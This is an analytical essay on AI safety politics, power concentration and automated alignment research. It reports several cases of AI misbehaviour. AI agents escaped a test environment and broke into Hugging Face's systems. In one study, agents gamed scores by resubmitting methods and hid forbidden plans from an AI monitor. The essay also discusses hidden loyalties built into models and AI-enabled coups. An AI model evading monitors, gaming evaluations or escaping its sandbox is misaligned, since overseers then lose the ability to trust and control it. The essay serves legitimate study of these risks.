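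Still, the letter was put together with political skill. Two non-profits helped organize it: Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 1047. The blogger thezvi admired the wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked for preparations rather than a slowdown, used "pacing" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", and left out the worst dangers, so people with quite different opinions could all sign it.

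The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories, whose opinions differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion. In a reply included in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, Anthropic pointed to research it had published the month before. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* dates the AI Kill Switch Act and an amended FRONTIER Act to July 23, five days before the letter, so neither bill was a response to it. The sponsor of the Kill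 Switch Act was reacting to OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ChinaTalk's hosts also discussed why that hack had caught the public's attention when years of talk about extinction hadn't.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the campaign, uses this timeline to allege that effective altruists planned all of it. It traces the organizers' former jobs, donors and forum accounts, but these show only that people in a small field know one another. Reuters had already named both non-profits on the day of the launch.

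The letter's vocabulary, at least, seems to have spread. Amodei called his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models, invited other companies to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Companies could in principle agree not to go below a certain number before a certain date. They would first have to agree on the test text and on how to split it into pieces, or their scores wouldn't be comparable. The proposal is modest, but it is the kind of technical tool the signatories had asked for.

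Legislation was slower. In late September the heads of the main companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relied largely on internal and external auditors. On November 30 Amodei asked Congress for more, including mandatory risk assessments and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

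Some employees used their positions more boldly, supporting a ban their employers had not asked for. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the current employees who backed the Sanders–Casar bill.

That is unusual. The main weakness of influence that comes from a job is that it works best when the employer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI could endorse a letter about pacing because it would bind their rivals too. It would have been much harder for their executives, and riskier for their staff, to sign a letter asking the government to make sure that neither company ever gained too much power. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the cost of such rules and small ones can't. Scott (2026)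 criticized the debate from the left in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. In *We Should Slow Down*, even a supporter who had missed the chance to sign found it dark to imagine two powerful companies as the gatekeepers to AI.

These critics disagree about nearly everything else, and Sacks opposes the rules that many of the others want, but they have a case on this point. The signatories got a hearing about misalignment and speed because of their technical expertise, but there is little sign yet that this expertise can do as much about the power of the companies that employ them.

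### Experts or a crowd

By 2026 the field was also debating whether it needed support from ordinary people. Transformer's article that spring argued that it did. According to the article, safety researchers had for years preferred long blog posts and private meetings, which left a gap for industry lobbyists and angry populists to fill. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours the industry, had reported raising more than $75 million. Researchers could not match that money, so they needed voters, workers and customers on their side.

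Those people mostly worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought campaigners should start from the concerns people already have. He said Congress would act on AI one way or another, and whoever turned up in an organized group would shape the result. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, complained in the same article that people in the field rarely try anything without proof that it will work. Grace had made a similar complaint four years earlier.

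Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagreed. He thought the field's greatest assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. A campaign that took up everyone's grievances might end up dropping its original concern, extinction. Demands that draw a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He admitted there was a huge gap between people who think of themselves as insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution.

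Leicht's position is a comparative advantage argument for a whole movement: experts have a kind of authority that organizers can't easily replace, so they should protect it. Like the original argument, it depends on somebody else doing the other job, in this case organizing the public, which others have partly taken on. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a new group, Irreplaceable, that has started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Experts don't have to run a mass movement for one to exist. But Leicht worries about what the movement will demand, and experts who stay away will have less say in that.

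Events later in the year partly supported each side. The employees' letter received attention because of expert authority, but public opinion played a larger role in the November elections. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth largest reason for the swing. In September, ChinaTalk's guests had noticed that safety researchers and members of the public angry about data centres were ending up on the same side, after long distrusting each other.

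A broader movement might also do more about power concentration than the experts have. McCoy describes the underlying problem as unaccountable billionaires "seeking to concentrate an incredible amount of power in their companies". Many voters find it easier to care about who controls AI than about whether an AI system's goals match its training. Some experts are also more concerned about who controls AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he calls "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger.

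Neither experts nor crowds can do much in Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks majorities that large may exist for a few measures, including whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. Whistleblower protections would help an employee who learns that her company is seeking unchecked power as well as one who learns that its model is misaligned. In early December, AP found no consensus on what a final bill would contain. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill limited to those subjects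 could pass easily and leave out both misalignment and power concentration, much as Leicht feared.

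## From 2025: research on power concentration and the automation of alignment work

The claim that mathematicians should leave power concentration to others depends on whether the work needs skills they lack. That was hard to check when few people had described in detail how a small group might use AI to take power, or what would stop it. Two papers from 2025 supplied much of that detail. By 2026, the comparison with alignment work was also changing, because AI systems had started doing some alignment research.

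### Coups with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The worry is that AI could reduce the number of people a coup needs. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to overthrow a government, invade a country or run Amazon needs many other people to cooperate, which limits how outrageous the plan can be. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, that limit would disappear.

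Even without AI, coups have sometimes needed very few people. Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours mentions a 1967 coup in Dahomey that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten soldiers. Small plots can succeed because the people who could stop them hesitate out of fear, confusion, or a belief that the plotters already have support.

Hadshar describes several ways AI could concentrate power. A head of state could openly insist that military AI systems obey him personally, and years later use them to cancel an election. A company's chief executive could secretly have the company's AI build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the one after. If governments and armies then bought those systems, he could eventually give the systems orders. A country far ahead in hacking could seize or disable another's military AI. A group with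 an enormous lead in AI might outwit everyone else, though Hadshar admits this route sounds even more like science fiction.

Researchers have trained AI systems with hidden objectives, but so far the objectives have been basic and easy to detect. Nobody knows whether methods for hiding them or methods for detecting them will improve faster.

Hadshar worries that extreme wealth and people losing the ability to understand what is going on could contribute, alongside coups, to an extreme concentration of power. In one of her scenarios, America still holds elections, but parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that made them. Nobody has a job, so whoever offers the most generous handouts wins, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

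### Losing power with nobody taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today both because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century around 60% of national income has gone to labour. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself.

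Suppose AI then becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its investments loses to one that doesn't. Workers and employers stop paying for training for jobs that AI is about to take over, so the change comes sooner. Wages shrink, and people can buy less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies use their growing wealth to weaken any law that might slow the process.

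For a while, people might be richer than ever but have less influence. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford the basics despite a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

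The figures on wages and spending measure how much the economy depends on people now, not what voters would do once they noticed the change. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy, the state and culture would each lose the ability to correct the others. This argument is sensible, but no one has measured the effect. Their scenario isn't quite power concentration, because AI systems might end up with the power rather than any human. But the two overlap a lot, because a process that disempowers nearly everyone could easily leave a few people in power.

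### Insiders wrote both papers

The careers of Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden suggest that mapping power concentration did not mainly require training in political science or law. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, had worked on how quickly AI might improve. Hadshar also works at Forethought. Finnveden had written about how advanced AI might lock in a society's values or institutions, together with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who did strategic research for MIRI in 2013.

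*Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, including David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 report on AI and human extinction with Critch. Its listed affiliations include Charles University in Prague, the Montreal AI institute Mila, the University of Toronto, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the British research funding agency ARIA, but no law school or politics department.

These people came from inside or close to the AI safety field, though some of those at AI institutes may have studied politics first, and they were able to do the early conceptual work. Flynn called this kind of work disentanglement in 2017 and doubted that it depended much on any particular expertise. Their success at it is poor evidence that they could get a law passed. It also doesn't show how well constitutional scholars would have done the same work, since hardly any had tried.

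### What the remedies require

The 80,000 Hours audio version of Hadshar's profile lists ways to reduce the risk, and the first column below follows that list. The sorting and the last column are a judgement about what each remedy would require.

| Remedy | Main skill | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems to follow the law | Technical | Lawyers to work out what that means in practice |
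| Test the written rules for an AI's behaviour for gaps that would let it help a power grab | Technical | Somebody able to make the company fix them |
| Audit AI systems for hidden loyalties | Technical | Access to the systems |
| Tighten security inside AI companies | Technical | Executives who accept limits on themselves |
| Build AI tools that help people reason and coordinate | Technical | Users who have good grounds to trust them |
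| Write contracts that stop any one party gaining too much influence over government AI | Legal | Officials willing to insist |
| Require openness about what AI systems can do and how companies use them | Legal | Technical advice on what to disclose |
| Protect whistleblowers | Legal | Legislators' votes |
| Share the best AI systems with bodies such as Congress | Political | Strong security |
| Build data centres in democracies outside America | Political | Engineers and a lot of money |

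Five of the ten items on this list are mainly technical, though someone else might classify a couple of them differently, and the count doesn't show which matter most. Still, the list is good evidence that machine-learning researchers have something to offer. Hadshar names six organizations that have worked on the problem or taken an interest in it, and two of them, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, are technical safety groups.

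The skill argument is stronger in the last column. An auditor can't find a hidden loyalty in a system she isn't allowed to examine. Hadshar also warns that people in authority could remove a safeguard as soon as it got in their way. So the field's skills may be enough to design about half of these remedies, but making a powerful company or president accept them takes law and politics.

Some technical work also avoids the choice between the two problems. An audit that checks whether anyone has tampered with an AI system's goals could catch a scheming executive or a scheming AI. In the invented example with 100 units of alignment work and 42 of power work, an eleventh researcher added 0.095 to total value through alignment alone or 0.091 through power work alone. If a year of auditing gave 6 units of alignment work and 3 of power work at once, she would add

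ln(106/100) + ln(45/42) = 0.058 + 0.069 = 0.127

Auditing is then her best option by a clear margin, even though she would produce less of either kind of work than a specialist with her abilities. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar mix of work. They want research on how large numbers of people and AI systems interact, which could suit a mathematician. They also want ways to estimate how much influence people have lost and efforts to protect the influence they still have.

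### Keep it in mind, unless you are well placed

None of this led Hadshar to tell technical researchers to switch. In her profile, which 80,000 Hours published in April 2025 and updated that December, she advises most people to bear the risk of power concentration in mind but not work on it directly. For someone well placed to work on it, she says that doing so is probably the best option.

Her reasons are that the research is at an early stage, there are few jobs, and there aren't yet solutions she would confidently send lots of people to work on. Clumsy efforts could also backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince rivals that they need to hurry because everyone else is already doing so. A rule that puts officials in charge of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the government to. These reasons have little to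 do with whether someone studied mathematics or politics.

She therefore tells people to do something else if they lack good judgement on such matters, or lack feedback from someone who has it. She also recommends projects that would be hard to misuse. Audits and transparency rules are harder to misuse than a detailed account of how a takeover might work.

This resembles Flynn's 2017 advice about AI policy, and it has the same awkward consequence that most alignment researchers should stay where they are for now, even though few others are doing the work. Only a few dozen people work on power concentration, and not all of them full time. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

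Hadshar has a stake in this area because she researches it, so her advice steering most readers away from it is more believable. She doesn't explain how people can tell whether they are well placed to work on it. For employees of AI companies, the answer may depend more on their position than on their training. According to the profile, keeping the risk in mind is especially important for people in AI companies and in AI governance and safety.

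### When the AI obeys the wrong person

Besides speeding up AI, alignment work could do harm if the person or group an AI system obeys is dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem and gives the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Better alignment makes the system more useful to the government and less likely to cause an accident that would deter the government from using it.

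The problem doesn't arise every time someone misuses AI. Guest and colleagues define an aligned system as one that does what its developer intends. If a company doesn't want its chatbot to tell customers how to make a bioweapon, a better aligned chatbot will refuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards to avoid harm. When a tester of the early version posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, by name, which helped the user but was far from what OpenAI wanted.

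Other writers go further. *The Alignment Trap*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that human limitations have always restrained repressive governments, and that perfectly obedient AI would remove those restraints. *Alignment is not all you need* uses the term "power distribution problem" for what would remain once alignment was solved.

A commenter on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* gave the standard reply, which is that preventing an AI system from doing harm on a bad person's orders takes two steps. First, the system must not do harmful things for its own reasons, whoever is in charge, because there's no point in choosing who gives orders to a system that doesn't follow them. Then somebody has to make sure that only people with good intentions can command it, or at least filter what others ask for.

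The logic is right, but it doesn't follow that people should do the work in that order. Deciding who may command powerful AI could take many years of legislation and negotiation. If researchers work out how to make AI obedient before anyone has made progress on that decision, the AI will obey whoever happens to own it.

A rough calculation shows when that would make alignment research harmful. Suppose, with invented values, that an aligned AI system in good hands is worth 1, an aligned system in bad hands is worth −10, a misaligned system is worth −10 whoever switches it on, and not using powerful AI at all is worth 0. Let *q* be the chance that the person in charge is bad. If everybody would have used a misaligned system anyway, solving alignment changes the expected value by

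11(1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 11(1 − *q*)

because good people go from −10 to 1 and bad people go from −10 to −10. This is never negative. If bad people would have held back for fear that the system would turn on them, they go from 0 to −10, and the change is

11(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 11 − 21*q*

If nobody would have dared to use it, good people gain only 1, and the change is

(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*

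| Who would use a misaligned system | Solving alignment does good if the chance of a bad principal is below |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% |
| Only well-meaning people | 52% |
| Nobody | 9% |

The reply is strongest in the first row. Companies already release AI systems whose goals they can't fully verify, which looks more like that row than the last. Would-be dictators might be more careful, since Hadshar lists distrust of AI as a possible deterrent, but they might also be reckless. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that anyone who tries to take over with AI will have to trust it with the takeover and can't easily use people to control it. That would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. Stopping human coups would then also help against misalignment.

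Guest and colleagues remain confident that alignment work does much more good than harm, provided that society deals with the problem. They suggest licences for developers of powerful AI, limits on who can use large computing clusters, and better security to stop thieves copying the systems. Security matters because anyone with a copy of a language model can remove most of its safety features for only hundreds of dollars. They note that limiting access to clusters might itself raise worries about concentrated power.

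Nearly all of these remedies lie outside alignment research, so an alignment researcher's work is worth more if other people succeed at theirs. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic formula in the invented examples over a plain sum, because in that formula the value depends on the product of alignment work and power work.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Every version of the skill argument has also assumed that alignment needs trained people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of one kind of alignment research AI could do without such people. The paper came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026.

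The researchers chose ten ways in which language models misbehave, including lying under pressure, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, four AI agents surveyed earlier research. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small language model, wrote it up as a short paper, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent read the others' results and tried again.

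The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. If an agent closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 50% but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one test and ignoring another. It also couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, train on the test questions, or noticeably damage the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

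For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never been told about. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always did better in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in technical safety research, and 2.5 years on average, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had published on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, and it took the agents an average of 6.4 hours to get there. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities.

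### How fair was the comparison?

Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, with good reason. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it did, while the agents saw their scores and could try again on the same tests used for the comparison. Human researchers would also improve if they could run an experiment every half hour.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure, compared with about four human ideas. This favours the agents, because if every method were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value, and the best of four only about 1. Chen and colleagues mention this bias, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

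The result is still hard to dismiss, because the agents cost much less than the people, and a company that wants a known fault fixed may not care whether the contest was fair. Each human hour cost $150, so one idea from a person who used all eight hours cost $1,200. Each agent hour cost about $4 in computing fees for the agent itself, so five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $128, excluding the chips for training and the other AI systems involved.

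The experiment also tested whether people could help the agents by suggesting a starting idea. Thirty runs began with a human idea and thirty let the agents choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups began by reading the published research, almost all of which people presumably wrote. In a separate test, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with that reading and 20.7% without it, though the size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one run in each condition. The agents may still need the research published over the past ten years, even if they don't need a researcher to suggest ideas.

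Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what AI companies might do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The score covers only the same ten failures, none of which is obedience to the wrong person, so even a perfect score would leave the bad principal problem unchanged.

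### If machines do the alignment work

One conclusion is that technically trained people should move to work that needs human judgement and legitimacy. If a few hundred dollars of computing could do most of a researcher's work for a year, she gives up very little by leaving research, even if she is no better at politics than before. Political decisions are harder to hand over to AI. It can draft a bill, but people accept a law partly because those who passed it had the right to.

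The invented example can show how strong this argument is. Let AI add *R* units of alignment work on its own, so that *A* = 10(10 − *x*) + *R*. With the same logarithmic values as before and *n* political scientists, the best number of researchers to move becomes

*x* = 5 + *R*/20 − 3*n*/8

With fourteen political scientists, none of the ten researchers should move if AI adds nothing. If AI adds 50 units, 2.25 of them should move, and if it adds 100, as much as all ten produce together, 4.75 should.

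Now suppose that AI can't work alone but doubles what each researcher produces, so that *A* = 20(10 − *x*). Doubling *A* adds ln(2) to the total value whatever *x* is, so the best *x* doesn't change and nobody should move. If everyone stays put, AI adds the same amount of alignment work in both cases, so whether a researcher should move depends on whether the AI can do that work without her.

The first case also assumes that AI does no work on power concentration. If AI adds 100 units of alignment work and 40 units of work on power concentration, again nobody should switch fields. Automation is a reason to switch only if alignment work is easier to automate than the alternative.

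The opposite conclusion is that technical experts become more valuable, because somebody has to supervise the AI. Chen and colleagues lean this way, suggesting that people choose or build the tests, AI searches for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. AI can't search this way for solutions to failures that have yet to appear, because nobody has written tests for them. Other failures may show up only after an AI system has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that automated research is most dangerous on questions where human judgement is flawed, since mistakes could then go unnoticed.

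The agents' conduct supports this too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was also an AI system. A person who spent one hour checking each attempt would need about 40 full working weeks.

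Both conclusions can hold for different people. Someone who can tell when a test measures the wrong thing, or when a result is too good to be true, could become far more productive with a hundred agents working for her. Someone whose main skill is inventing fixes for well-known faults has more reason to consider other work, because the agents did best at that task. Years of practice are a weaker reason for alignment researchers to stay in the field than they used to be if that practice was in work AI can now do for little money.

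A company may need only a few supervisors, which also matters for power concentration. Hadshar imagines companies that lay off their staff and replace them with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. Alignment researchers are among the employees best able to notice a hidden loyalty and refuse to build it. If an executive replaces thirty of them with agents and a single trusted supervisor, that supervisor is the only one left who might refuse. A technical researcher who stays on as a supervisor may therefore be doing some work on power concentration without changing jobs, but only if she can see what the agents are building and is protected when she objects.
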